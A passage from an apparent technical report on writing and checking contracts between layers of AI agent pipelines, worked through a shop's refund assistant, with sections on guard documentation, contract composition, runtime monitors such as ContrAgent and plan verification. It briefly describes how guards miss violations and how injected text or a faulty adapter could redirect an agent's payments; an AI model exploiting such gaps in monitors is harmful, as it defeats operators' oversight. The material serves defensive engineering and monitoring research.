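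Requests to customer-service assistants are often just as open. Stoica and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund, and the airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had said. They suggest that the airline could have specified its policies so that software could verify the chatbot's answers.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) says that developers need machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could specify a learned component completely. A partial specification can still be easy to write. Nobody can write down everything that makes a refund plan sensible, but "at most one refund step per order" takes one line. The openness of language explains why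 developers don't specify a planner fully, but it is a poor reason to specify nothing.

Suppliers of general models also don't know what their customers will build. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no practical way to monitor later use. These suppliers can state only general conditions. For example, ConductAtlas interprets Meta's documentation for Llama 4 to mean that Meta assumes developers will add further safeguards. Writing that assumption down is useful, but Meta can't know what those safeguards would need to catch in a refund pipeline.

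### Changes that cross team boundaries

An accurate list of assumptions goes out of date when somebody changes a layer, and that person may not know who relies on that layer. Sculley and colleagues at Google called the unknown users of a model's output "undeclared consumers". Suppose the developers of the shop's classifier log its confidence scores for their own use, and another team starts using the logged scores to decide which refunds need human review. The developers have no reason to notice unless they control access to the log.

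Improving the classifier can then do harm. Suppose its scores are too low at first, so that messages scored 0.6 have the right label 90% of the time. The second team therefore lets the pipeline handle every message scored 0.6 or higher. The developers later correct the scores, and 0.6 now means the label is right 60% of the time. The classifier does better on its own test, but messages with much less reliable labels now pass the same cut-off.

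Sculley and colleagues sum up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were mainly describing a single model, where changing one input can alter how much the model relies on all the others. The slogan is an exaggeration for a whole pipeline, since changing the classifier doesn't affect the payment service's limit per call, but it is a fair warning about layers that exchange scores or free text. They draw on engineering experience at one company and give no counts of how often such changes cause trouble.

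Operators who rent a language model face the same risk if the supplier changes the model without changing its name. Freezing a version helps, but Sculley and colleagues note that frozen copies go stale and need maintenance. Safety documents can also fall out of date. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that documents people compile and approve by hand can't keep up with pipelines that deploy new models every week. Zhao proposes an automated replacement and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the difference in speed is real.

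Assumptions also end up in places that only one team reads. Schuler observes in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* that they may stay embedded in prompts, validators and the code that wraps a model. For example, the system prompt for the shop's planner might include the sentence "The payment service enforces all limits." The payment team could correct this assumption, but they never see the planner's prompt.

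### What suppliers gain from writing

Published test scores give suppliers little reason to describe what their component needs from others. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, benchmarks for guards, like the guards themselves, mostly focus on whether an agent performs a forbidden action. A supplier can score well on such a benchmark without stating which earlier events the guard has to see. It is fairly safe to infer that this discourages documentation.

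Customers don't seem to reward good documentation either. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety terms in its card. The developer's identity mattered much more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more of these terms than Qwen's. But all 500 models were popular, so the study could have missed a difference between popular and obscure ones. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites earlier research which found that this kind of documentation often lacks a clear purpose or any incentive within the organisation.

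The effects of liability and secrecy are harder to establish. A written assumption could help a customer's lawyer show that the supplier knew about a weakness. A precise account of what a guard misses could help attackers, and details about training could help competitors. These are inferences from what suppliers stand to lose, without direct evidence of their decisions or reasons. Liability might even encourage disclosure, because a supplier that has stated a condition can blame an operator who ignored it. Laws that require disclosure also change suppliers' incentives, though Chae and colleagues note that those in the EU and California apply mainly to models trained with the most computing power.

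### What current documentation states

Suppliers of guards do state some conditions of use. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that classifies content against a policy the operator writes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends it for that purpose and advises against using it to converse with end users. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that the guard suits cases where speed matters less than high-quality, explainable labels. This is an assumption about the rest of the pipeline, and the shop would violate it by running the guard alongside a payment call that doesn't wait for the verdict.

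The safety metrics in the technical report, however, measure how the model behaves in chat, the use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI had good reason to run these tests, since anyone can download the model and use it that way. But the results don't help the shop judge how reliably the guard would apply a refund policy.

The documentation for Meta's Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, is specific about the input. With the standard prompt in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the model receives a conversation but judges only the last message, using hazard categories such as violent crimes, defamation and privacy. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists one extra category for tool calls, the abuse of code interpreters. An excessive refund seems to fit none of these. A developer could work out from this that the guard won't catch the shop's second refund, but only if they thought to check.

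Performance on one kind of violation is also a poor predictor of performance on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the older Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in one test set and 54% of the attacks on agents in another, with similar false-alarm rates.

Software that connects guards to a pipeline can discard even the conditions that suppliers do state. Mozilla.ai publishes a library called any-guardrail that lets developers call many guards in the same way. Its documentation pages *gpt-oss-safeguard* and *Llama Guard* show that both guards return the same type of output, with a field called "valid". In gpt-oss-safeguard, "valid" means that the text complies with the operator's own policy, while in Llama Guard it means that the text falls into none of the hazard categories. A developer can therefore swap one guard for the other and change what the verdict means without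 seeing an error message. Guards with fixed categories also differ from one another. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that these differences prevented it from scoring several such guards directly against its own models.

Model documentation is common but vague. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% referred to a usage policy. The safety sections often contained only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and omitted how the developers had tested the model or when it had failed. Such a disclaimer is useless as an assumption because no input or operating environment could violate it.

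Two smaller samples had similar results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 model cards covered out-of-scope uses, and that the cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Both this study and Chae and colleagues' analysis of safety content searched for keywords, so they probably overstate how much information a developer could use.

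### The case for testing the whole pipeline instead

A team might reasonably decide not to write down more of its assumptions. Stoica and colleagues want better specifications but acknowledge that they are expensive to write. Engineers have languages for writing unambiguous specifications, and use them mainly where failure is extremely expensive, as in chip design or the control of nuclear reactors. Most everyday software, including many databases and operating systems, is tested only on common cases, because a crash does little harm and a restart fixes it. A shop that occasionally refunds 100 euros too much could also decide that such testing is enough.

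No list of assumptions would be complete. Garlan and colleagues had the source code for every part and still found the conflicting assumptions only when they combined the parts.

Capable models may also repair many mismatches that nobody foresaw. Stoica and colleagues list tolerance of ambiguity as a main strength of language models. People rarely spell everything out either, and they ask when something is unclear. A model can also request clarification, or state its assumptions in its answer. A good planner might flag two refunds on one order as odd and check with staff. However, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents seldom acted on such warning signs.

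The Ariane report also gives a strong reason to test the whole system. Engineers had simulated many complete flights, but they replaced the navigation units with software imitations, partly because they considered the real units fully qualified. The Board concluded that simulations with the real units could have revealed the fault. Those simulations could have done so even if nobody had written down the limit on horizontal velocity or known about it.

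Training the whole system together goes further because it can remove the boundary where an assumption fails. If one model reads the message and plans the refund, there is no separate classifier whose label could be wrong. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of models in which each corrects the output of the one before, and warn that improving a single model can make the whole chain worse. One remedy they suggest is to train the first model to make the corrections itself. Schuler proposes contracts between components, but accepts that developers may want tight coupling between learned parts and that too many contracts make a system slower and harder to maintain.

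These arguments are convincing for frequent, minor failures, since a test will probably reveal them and the operator can tolerate any that testing misses, but they are weaker for rare, serious ones.

### Why a passing test is hard to interpret

A test of the whole pipeline covers only the versions used in it. With four layers and three versions of each, the shop could assemble 3⁴ = 81 pipelines from 12 components. It needs to test only the ones it deploys, but every update to a layer creates a new one. Contracts could limit retesting to the layer that changed if they cover everything the other layers rely on. Schuler points out that a new model can keep the same output format and still make different errors, in which case broader tests may be necessary despite the contract.

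A passing test also doesn't show which layer the result depended on. If the shop had tested the whole pipeline at launch with the two broken lamps, the case would have gone to a member of staff because the planner could only refund whole orders at the time. The team could easily have concluded instead that the payment service enforced the limit per order.

Garlan and colleagues point out that early prototypes reveal a mismatch fairly easily but don't help engineers diagnose or correct it. Li and colleagues describe an "attribution gap" in work on neural networks. When researchers leave their assumptions about a network unstated and a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible.

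End-to-end training leaves the boundaries between a model and outside services in place. A single model that reads messages and plans refunds still sends calls to a payment service, and its developers still have to know whether the refund limit applies to each call or to each order.

Somebody also has to think of the right tests. The Ariane engineers knew the trajectory their rocket was supposed to follow, so a realistic simulation would have included the dangerous values. Customers of a refund assistant follow no such plan, so a tester has to imagine cases like two broken lamps, or two conversations on different days. Once someone has imagined such a case, stating the assumption takes little more work. AI may reduce that remaining work. The agent that Weng and colleagues used to derive constraints from descriptions of model calls could produce a first draft for people to correct, so Stoica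 and colleagues' concern about cost may matter less than it did in 2024.

Nobody yet knows how much an hour spent writing down assumptions improves safety compared with an hour of testing. Stoica and colleagues argue from examples, and Schuler has planned an evaluation but not yet reported results. The Ariane Board recommended both complete simulations and a search for implicit assumptions. For teams that can't do both everywhere, Schuler suggests writing contracts where a boundary matters for safety or policy, where the rules change often, or where somebody expects to replace a component. The boundary between the shop's planner and its payment service meets all three criteria. Testing the whole pipeline should be enough for the tone of the assistant's replies, which probably meets none of them.

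## What would a contract between two layers have to say?

A contract for the boundary between the shop's planner and its payment service can build on a notation from 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, writes

*P* {*Q*} *R*

for the statement that if *P* is true before the program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it finishes. *P* is the precondition and *R* the postcondition. Two programs fit together if the first one's postcondition is the second one's precondition:

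if *P* {*Q*₁} *R*₁ and *R*₁ {*Q*₂} *R*, then *P* {*Q*₁; *Q*₂} *R*.

Hoare expected such proofs to expose hidden assumptions. One of his examples is a program that works only because of how a particular machine handles numbers too large for it. Any attempt to prove the program correct without mentioning the machine will fail, so the programmer has to rewrite the program or list the machine's behaviour as a precondition. The fault that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 involved a similar unlisted condition.

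*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares preconditions and postconditions to the terms of a business contract. In its example, a courier in Paris promises to deliver a package within four hours if the customer pays 100 francs and the package weighs at most 5 kilograms. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a customer who meets the listed conditions owes nothing more. The shop's payment service had a hidden clause, because its limit per order worked only if it received a single call per order. A contract also assigns fault to the caller when a precondition is false and to the called program when a postcondition is false.

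Meyer advises against checking the same condition in both the caller and the code it calls, because redundant checks make software more complex and therefore less reliable. This advice is reasonable when a programmer can read the caller's code. But a language model may satisfy a precondition a thousand times and violate it the next time, so the payment service should accept any call and check the condition before paying. Meyer calls this a "tolerant" contract and allows it, as long as the condition is removed from the caller's obligations.

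### The composition rule

A precondition describes the state before a program starts, but the layers of a pipeline affect one another throughout a run. The shop's planner, for example, may read the result of one payment call before it proposes the next. Computer scientists have extended preconditions to assumptions that must hold for as long as a component runs. In *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (1986), Stark credits early versions to Cliff Jones and to Misra and Chandy, in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981).

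Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, state a general rule. Suppose that a pipeline has *n* layers, that layer *i* has the assumption *A*ᵢ and the guarantee *G*ᵢ, and that the operator wants the whole pipeline to guarantee *G* as long as the outside world satisfies *A*. The operator has to show that

- every layer satisfies its own contract,
- *A* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ⇒ *A*ᵢ for every layer *i*,
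- *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ⇒ *G*,

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". In words: each layer does its part, the guarantees and the outside world together discharge every assumption, and the guarantees add up to the system-level property.

Only the first of these tasks requires examining the layers. The two implications concern only the written contracts, so a team can check them before building anything. Benveniste and colleagues later unified the many variants of such contracts in one mathematical theory.

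Abadi and Lamport stress that *A* is an assumption about the outside world and doesn't constrain it. A keyboard maker may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard can't prevent it. The shop could assume that customers report all their broken items in a single message, but its guarantee would then not apply to a customer who reports one item on Monday and another on Friday. An operator should therefore assume as little as possible about customers.

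### Layers that rely on each other

The rule allows two layers to discharge each other's assumptions. This reasoning is sometimes valid, even though it looks circular. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two programs that share the numbers *c* and *d*, both initially 0. One program repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. The first guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both at 0.

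The circular argument gives a false conclusion if "eventually becomes 1" replaces "is always 0" in the contracts. Each program still satisfies its contract, because it would copy a 1 if one ever appeared, but no 1 ever appears.

The argument works for "always" because a violation must have a first moment. Whichever program changed its number first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. If a program guarantees that it will eventually do something and never does, there is no first moment at which it broke the guarantee. The rule is therefore valid for circular reliance if the assumptions are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

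The contracts also need a stricter reading than the formula *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ *Ā*, which judges each run as a whole. As Abadi and Lamport explain in a note on their 1995 paper, a condition of that form permits a component to break its guarantee first if its surroundings break the assumption later. They instead require the guarantee to outlast the assumption by at least one step:

for every *n* ≥ 0, if *A* holds for the first *n* steps, then *G* holds for the first *n* + 1 steps.

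Suppose the shop's planner guarantees never to propose more than 200 euros of refunds on an order, assuming the payment service never overpays. The payment service guarantees never to overpay, assuming the planner never proposes too much. If both exceed the limit in the same run, then under the whole-run formula both have kept their contracts, because each one's assumption was false. Under the step-by-step reading, the planner has broken its contract, because it proposed too much before the payment service overpaid.

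For guarantees that something eventually happens, Stark also requires a proof that at least one condition in each circle of dependence holds in every run. It's usually easier to avoid the circle by giving one layer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the others.

Some safe pipelines will fail the check. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no compositional rule for circular reasoning can reject every false conclusion and also establish every true one.

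### Replacing a layer

A new component can safely take the place of an old one if it refines the old contract, which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In the notation of sets of behaviours, a contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) if

*A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

Meyer compares this to subcontracting. A subcontractor may accept heavier packages than the original courier or deliver them faster than the courier promised, but may not set a lower weight limit or deliver more slowly.

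Many improvements to AI components are not refinements. A new guard may catch more leaks than the old one but accept only chat messages, so it assumes more about its input. A new classifier may add the label "exchange", which weakens the old guarantee that every label comes from a list the planner can handle. A classifier with higher average accuracy may be worse at recognising reports of dangerous lamps. Whether it is a refinement depends on whether the contract gives an error rate for each label or only an average.

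The shop's planner stopped satisfying an unwritten contract when its developers added refunds for single items. If the old contract had specified at most one refund step per order, comparing it with the new one would have shown the problem before the update went live.

### What the contract of an AI layer has to cover

Software interface descriptions usually specify data types, for example that an order number is text and an amount is a number. Two calls for 150 euros satisfy any such description. An AI layer's contract also has to cover at least the following subjects.

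| Subject | Possible entry in the shop's contracts |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the labels | "Refund" means that the customer wants money back for a delivered item. "None of these" sends the message to staff. |
| Tested range | The error rates come from English chat messages of spring 2026. |
| Provenance and authority | The price comes from the order record. Only the staff's own software can mark a refund as approved. |
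| Facts about the whole task | The call comes with the total of unapproved refunds on the order so far. |
| Freshness | Nothing has changed the order record between the check and the payment. |
| Failed assumptions | The layer stops and names the assumption. It never substitutes an ordinary label or an empty reply. |
| Version | Classifier 3.2 with label list 5. |

The label "none of these" is useful only if the contract also specifies who handles it. Otherwise the classifier can correctly report that no label fits, and the planner may still treat the message as a refund request.

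The contract should state a layer's error rate and describe the messages it was measured on, because the rate may be quite different for other messages. The rate doesn't guarantee anything about a single message, but the shop can combine it with the rates of other layers, subject to the dependence problems described earlier.

Provenance is essential wherever a language model writes the data. A model can write "approved: true" in a payment call as easily as the order number. The payment service should therefore ignore that field unless the approval comes from software that only staff can use.

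Freshness matters because a check can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Meyer gives the example of a queue with limited space. A program checks that there is room, but by the time it adds an item, another program may have filled the queue.

Finally, the next layer must be able to tell a failed assumption from a normal result. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter's rejection of a request repeatedly led to a final answer that no agent had produced. If a contract had specified how the filter signals a block, the developers of the surrounding program would have had a defined case to handle.

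### Contracts for the refund assistant

The four teams behind the shop's assistant might write their contracts as follows.

| Layer | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | The text is one complete customer message in English. | It outputs a label from the current list or "none of these", and is wrong on at most 3% of messages like those in its test. |
| Planner | The label is correct, and the order record is current. | It proposes one refund step, with order number and price, for each item that the customer reports broken. |
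| Language model | Every step gives an order number and a price. | It writes one call for each step, with that order number and price. |
| Payment service | Each order receives at most one unapproved refund call. | Unapproved refunds on an order total at most 200 euros. |

The payment service's guarantee is the shop's rule, so the guarantees establish the system-level property if their assumptions hold. The next task is to show that they do. The shop's website can ensure that the classifier receives complete messages, and can send messages in other languages to staff. The order database supplies current records. The classifier guarantees a correct label only in most cases, so the shop has to treat wrong labels as a remaining risk. The language model's assumption follows from the planner's guarantee.

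No layer's guarantee satisfies the payment service's assumption. The planner guarantees the opposite for a customer with two broken lamps, because it proposes a separate step for each lamp. The conflict is visible in the table before any customer writes in or anyone runs a test.

No layer could discharge the assumption without more information, because none of them has the running total of refunds on the order. The classifier receives one message, the planner handles one conversation and the language model works from one plan.

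*Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* addresses the general form of this problem. Its method calculates the least restrictive contract that a missing component could have, given the overall goal and the contracts of the existing components. The shop's case is simple enough to work out by hand. Some component has to keep total unapproved refunds on each order at or below 200 euros, however many calls arrive.

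The payment service is better placed than the planner to add up the refunds, as suggested earlier, because every refund already has to pass through it. The planner could attempt this with a shared memory of all conversations, but it is a language model and can make mistakes, and other software may issue refunds without it.

Let *S* be the total of unapproved refunds already made on an order. When a call for *x* euros arrives without approval, the service calculates *S* + *x*. If the result is at most 200, it pays and adds *x* to *S*. Otherwise it pays nothing and passes the request to staff. In Hoare's notation,

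*S* ≤ 200 {handle one call} *S* ≤ 200.

*S* starts at 0. Under Hoare's rule for repetition, a condition that each round preserves still holds after any number of rounds. The limit therefore holds for any number of calls from any planner, and the payment service no longer needs its old assumption.

The new contract assumes that every refund goes through this service and that only staff can approve refunds. It also assumes that the service performs the check, reserves the money and updates *S* as one indivisible operation, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass. Ordinary software and access rights can meet these conditions, whereas "at most one call per order" depended on how a language model behaved.

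The running total doesn't prevent every duplicate refund. If a network fault makes the software resend a refund call for a 50-euro lamp, the customer receives 100 euros, which is still within the limit. To prevent this, each planned refund needs a unique identifier, and the service has to return the earlier result instead of issuing another refund when it receives the same identifier again.

For the two 150-euro lamps, the repaired service pays for one and sends the other to staff. The spending limit holds, but the customer has only half the money and may not know why. This resembles the partial refunds that Stettler and colleagues observed. If the shop wants staff to decide on the whole claim, the planner should send both items in one request, so that the payment service can check the total before paying anything. The planner may sometimes fail to do this, which would break the procedure,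 but the spending limit would still hold.

### Fields that must survive from layer to layer

A contract can also require a layer to leave certain data unchanged. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) develops this idea for agents that use tools. In one example, a policy gateway approves a payment to a merchant identified in the request by an alias. An adapter, a layer that translates requests into the form another system needs, then replaces the alias with a bank account number. If the adapter inserts the wrong account, the later checks may all pass, because the adapter's digital signature is valid, the payment tool is on the approved list, and a permit issued after the change matches the wrong account.

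Zheng and Yang give each component a contract with four parts:

*C*ᵢ = (*A*ᵢ, *G*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ).

For layer *i*, *A*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the assumptions and guarantees, *P*ᵢ lists the fields the layer must preserve, and *M*ᵢ lists the transformations it may make if it supplies proof. For example, an adapter may replace an alias with an account only if it supplies a signed statement from a trusted directory linking the two. The statement is valid for one task and a limited time, and separate software checks it.

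Their prototype has three layers: a memory, a policy gateway and an adapter. The gateway requires the memory to guarantee that it preserved the context, and the adapter requires the gateway to guarantee that the policy allows the action. A guarantee counts only after the verifier has checked the layer's output, so attaching the right label is not enough.

Data from outside needs separate approval. If an amount comes from an invoice, for example, a trusted validator has to approve that exact value for that field, and the value has to fall within a set range. Just before acting, the executing software checks that the permit is unused, the authorisation hasn't been revoked and the policy hasn't changed.

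Zheng and Yang also prove that if a decision depends on a field that an earlier layer has dropped, the layer that decides cannot distinguish between two situations that call for different decisions. It has to refuse in both or risk a mistake in one. For example, without the running total, the shop's original payment service could not tell a first call for 150 euros from a second.

To test the design, Zheng and Yang wrote 32 kinds of fault, placed each in four settings such as email and payments, and generated 20 variations of every combination, for a total of 2,560 cases. They compared the full contract with partial sets of controls.

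| Controls | Cases that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Policy and provenance checks at the gateway | 84.4% |
| Single-use permit for the final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway controls and a permit for the final action | 65.6% |
| Full contract | 0% |

The result shows that the software meets its specification on the faults its designers chose. The 20 variations change details such as names and amounts but keep the structure of the fault, so they add little evidence. The 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, also built the partial sets themselves and did not reproduce any competing product. Someone else's list of faults could produce quite different percentages.

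Zheng and Yang ran no language model. Their software inserted the harmful actions directly, on the assumption that an attacker fully controls the planner. That assumption is demanding for a safeguard, but it means the test can't show how often such faults occur in practice. Zheng and Yang state that the zero is not an estimate of real-world risk.

Leaving out any one of three safeguards allowed harm in 24 of the 128 combinations: the provenance of fields, the contract checks, or the requirement that every action pass the final check. Leaving out only the separate check against growing authority allowed no harm, because other checks covered the same faults. The full design also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and sent all 200 ambiguous ones for review, so it didn't achieve its result by blocking everything. The checks and the simulated action took a median of about 7 milliseconds, excluding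 network and model time.

Even this detailed contract would probably miss the shop's original problem, because both lamp refunds have an allowed amount, a correct account and their own unused permit, and none of the checks that Zheng and Yang describe adds up amounts across permits. The shop could make the running total a required field, but only if somebody realised that it mattered. The design also doesn't correct mistakes in the data it relies on, so if the directory lists the wrong bank account, the payment will go there even though its proofs are complete.

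### Finding what belongs in the contract

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests finding these requirements with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that Leveson helped to develop and that engineers use in aviation. A team lists the people the system affects and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. Next, it asks which behaviour of the whole system could cause that loss, writes a requirement that excludes the behaviour, and translates the requirement into a rule that software can check.

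Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and, although every tool works correctly, reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

The user values privacy, so the loss is a disclosure of private information. The requirement is that emails contain no private information without the user's permission. The checkable rule is that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The details of an event are private from everyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from those details is at least as private.

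Meeting attendees value prompt notice, which leads to a rule that every attendee must get an email after each change. Doshi and colleagues distinguish actions that software should block, require, allow without asking, or allow only once the user confirms. To apply such rules, the software needs labels from each tool that describe its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how trustworthy its output is.

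In the shop, the owner values money, and one loss is paying out more than 200 euros on an order without approval. The team would then ask how the pipeline could cause this, and might think of two refunds in one conversation, refunds in two conversations, a resent call or a refund through other software. The method can't ensure that the team thinks of all four, but it directs attention to how the whole pipeline behaves.

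Evidence that the method works for AI agents is still limited. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar assistant's tools and had software search every trace up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the search quickly found a leak of private data. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule events and notify people. However, they tested a simplified model rather than a running agent, and the search doesn't cover longer traces. Precise requirements for a general-purpose assistant are hard to state, so they also limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, which would include the shop's refund assistant.

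### A property for the whole pipeline

Qu and colleagues try to define what any secure agent should guarantee, so that developers don't have to start from nothing. The property, which they call intent-to-execution integrity, has four conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user. | Text inside an uploaded invoice can't cause a refund. |
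| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only permitted destinations. | One customer's address doesn't appear in a reply to another. |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant content doesn't change a decision. | Flattery in a message doesn't change its label. |
| Tool integrity | A tool does only what its description states. | The order lookup doesn't also send data to another company. |

Judgment integrity has a formal definition. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the decision on a request *q* with data *d*, then

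*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every irrelevant addition *δ*. An addition is irrelevant if it wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. This makes the condition hard to check, because one needs to know what the correct answer depends on. Qu and colleagues accept that it is the least developed of the four, but argue that omitting it would hide a real gap. An agent that reviews papers can be too generous to a paper that praises itself without making a single forbidden tool call.

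They argue that the four conditions are sufficient because an agent does only three things at any step: it reasons, constructs an action or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data flow integrity protect the construction, and tool integrity protects the execution. An attack would have to corrupt at least one of these three activities, so no attack would succeed if all four conditions held.

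None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues assessed fully enforces all four conditions. CaMeL, which derives the sequence of actions only from the user's request, fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but not the other two. These ratings come from analysing each design, not from new tests. Combining defences is an obvious response, and the four conditions help show which gaps would remain. For example, a system might choose the correct tool call but run a malicious tool, or confine a tool tightly but run it for the wrong reason.

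One objection is that no practical system can meet such a strict standard. Qu and colleagues reply that the standard is a target, much as a definition of correctness is useful for programs that nobody can yet fully verify. That seems right, but the target is incomplete for the shop. Their argument concerns attacks, and the customer with two broken lamps was not attacking the system. He asked for 300 euros, every tool did what its description stated, and the pipeline carried out his intent faithfully. All four conditions can hold while the shop's rule is broken, because the rule expresses the operator's intent, which the customer has no reason to share. The shop would have to add its spending limit to the end-to-end property as a separate requirement.

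## How can a contract be checked when a layer is a language model?

The shop's repaired payment service is ordinary software, so an engineer can show from its code that unapproved refunds on an order stay within 200 euros. The planner has no such code, so nobody can use the same method to prove that it will propose one refund step for each broken lamp. The shop can still check the planner by examining the steps it proposes.

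| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software watches every tool call | This run has broken no written rule so far | Other runs, and anything the rules omit |
| Software proves a plan correct before the agent acts | Every run that follows the plan obeys the rules | Whether the agent follows the plan and the tools behave as described |
| People measure many runs | How often the layer keeps its contract on similar tasks | What happens in the next run |

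### Watching the trace

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the software consults the user. It can also stop the agent, substitute another action or have a language model reconsider. The software prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, with delays of milliseconds.

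AgentSpec has no words for "after" or "until", so a developer has to program any dependence on earlier actions into a condition. ContrAgent, the software of Xiao and colleagues, makes time part of the language. It first turns each tool call into true-or-false statements, such as whether the call is a refund and whether the amount is at most 42 dollars. Counters keep track of quantities such as the number of calls. A contract then combines these statements with operators for time, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". One of their guarantees requires approval before any refund and limits each refund to 42 dollars. In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", it amounts to

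(¬*refund* U *approval*) ∧ G(*refund* → *amount* ≤ 42).

If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the second half becomes false and no later event can make it true again. The software blocks the call before any money moves.

An unfinished run is harder to judge because the agent may still do what the contract requires. ContrAgent therefore gives each contract one of three verdicts after every event. FAIL means that the guarantee can no longer be met, while the assumption still can. IDLE means that the assumption can no longer be met, so the contract requires nothing of the agent. In all other cases the verdict is ACTIVE.

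Suppose the shop's contract assumes that a lookup returns the order the agent asked for. The contract guarantees that unapproved refunds total at most 200 euros and that the customer eventually gets a confirmation of every refund.

| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns the right order | ACTIVE | Nothing has gone wrong |
| The agent refunds 150 euros | ACTIVE | The confirmation can still come |
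| The agent proposes another 150 euros | FAIL | The total would be 300 euros, so the software blocks the call and deletes it from the trace |
| The agent asks staff to decide on the second lamp | ACTIVE | The blocked call no longer counts |
| The session ends without a confirmation | FAIL | The confirmation can no longer come |

If the lookup had returned another customer's order, the verdict would have been IDLE. After a block, the model receives a short message that names the contract and, where possible, the step the model should take first. ContrAgent only counts within one session, so the shop would still have to supply Monday's total when the customer returns on Friday.

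When a finished trace is replayed, the final verdict is IDLE if the assumption failed at any point, even if the agent had already broken its guarantee by then. An auditor who reads only the final verdict can therefore miss a violation. Checking the verdict after each event avoids this problem, as does Abadi and Lamport's step-by-step reading.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The operating procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

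| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the model does not see the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure is in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task, compared with 1.3 seconds for the second model. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because monitoring the weaker model doesn't make it more capable.

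These results are strong, but the test suited the method because each procedure came with a formal structure that the researchers could convert into contracts. Most businesses have a policy written in prose. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software.

### Proving a plan before acting

A monitor that stops a bad step can leave the agent halfway through a task with no permitted way to finish. To prevent this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan, which software verifies before the agent calls any tool.

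The plan is a small program with branches. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight booking, and the airline's policy requires a check that none of the flights has already taken place. The agent's plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny, an automated program verifier, follows every branch and rejects the plan because one branch reaches the cancellation without the required check. Dafny also checks whether each call meets its tool's precondition and whether the plan could get stuck. The planner receives an explanation of the error and has a limited number of attempts to repair the plan.

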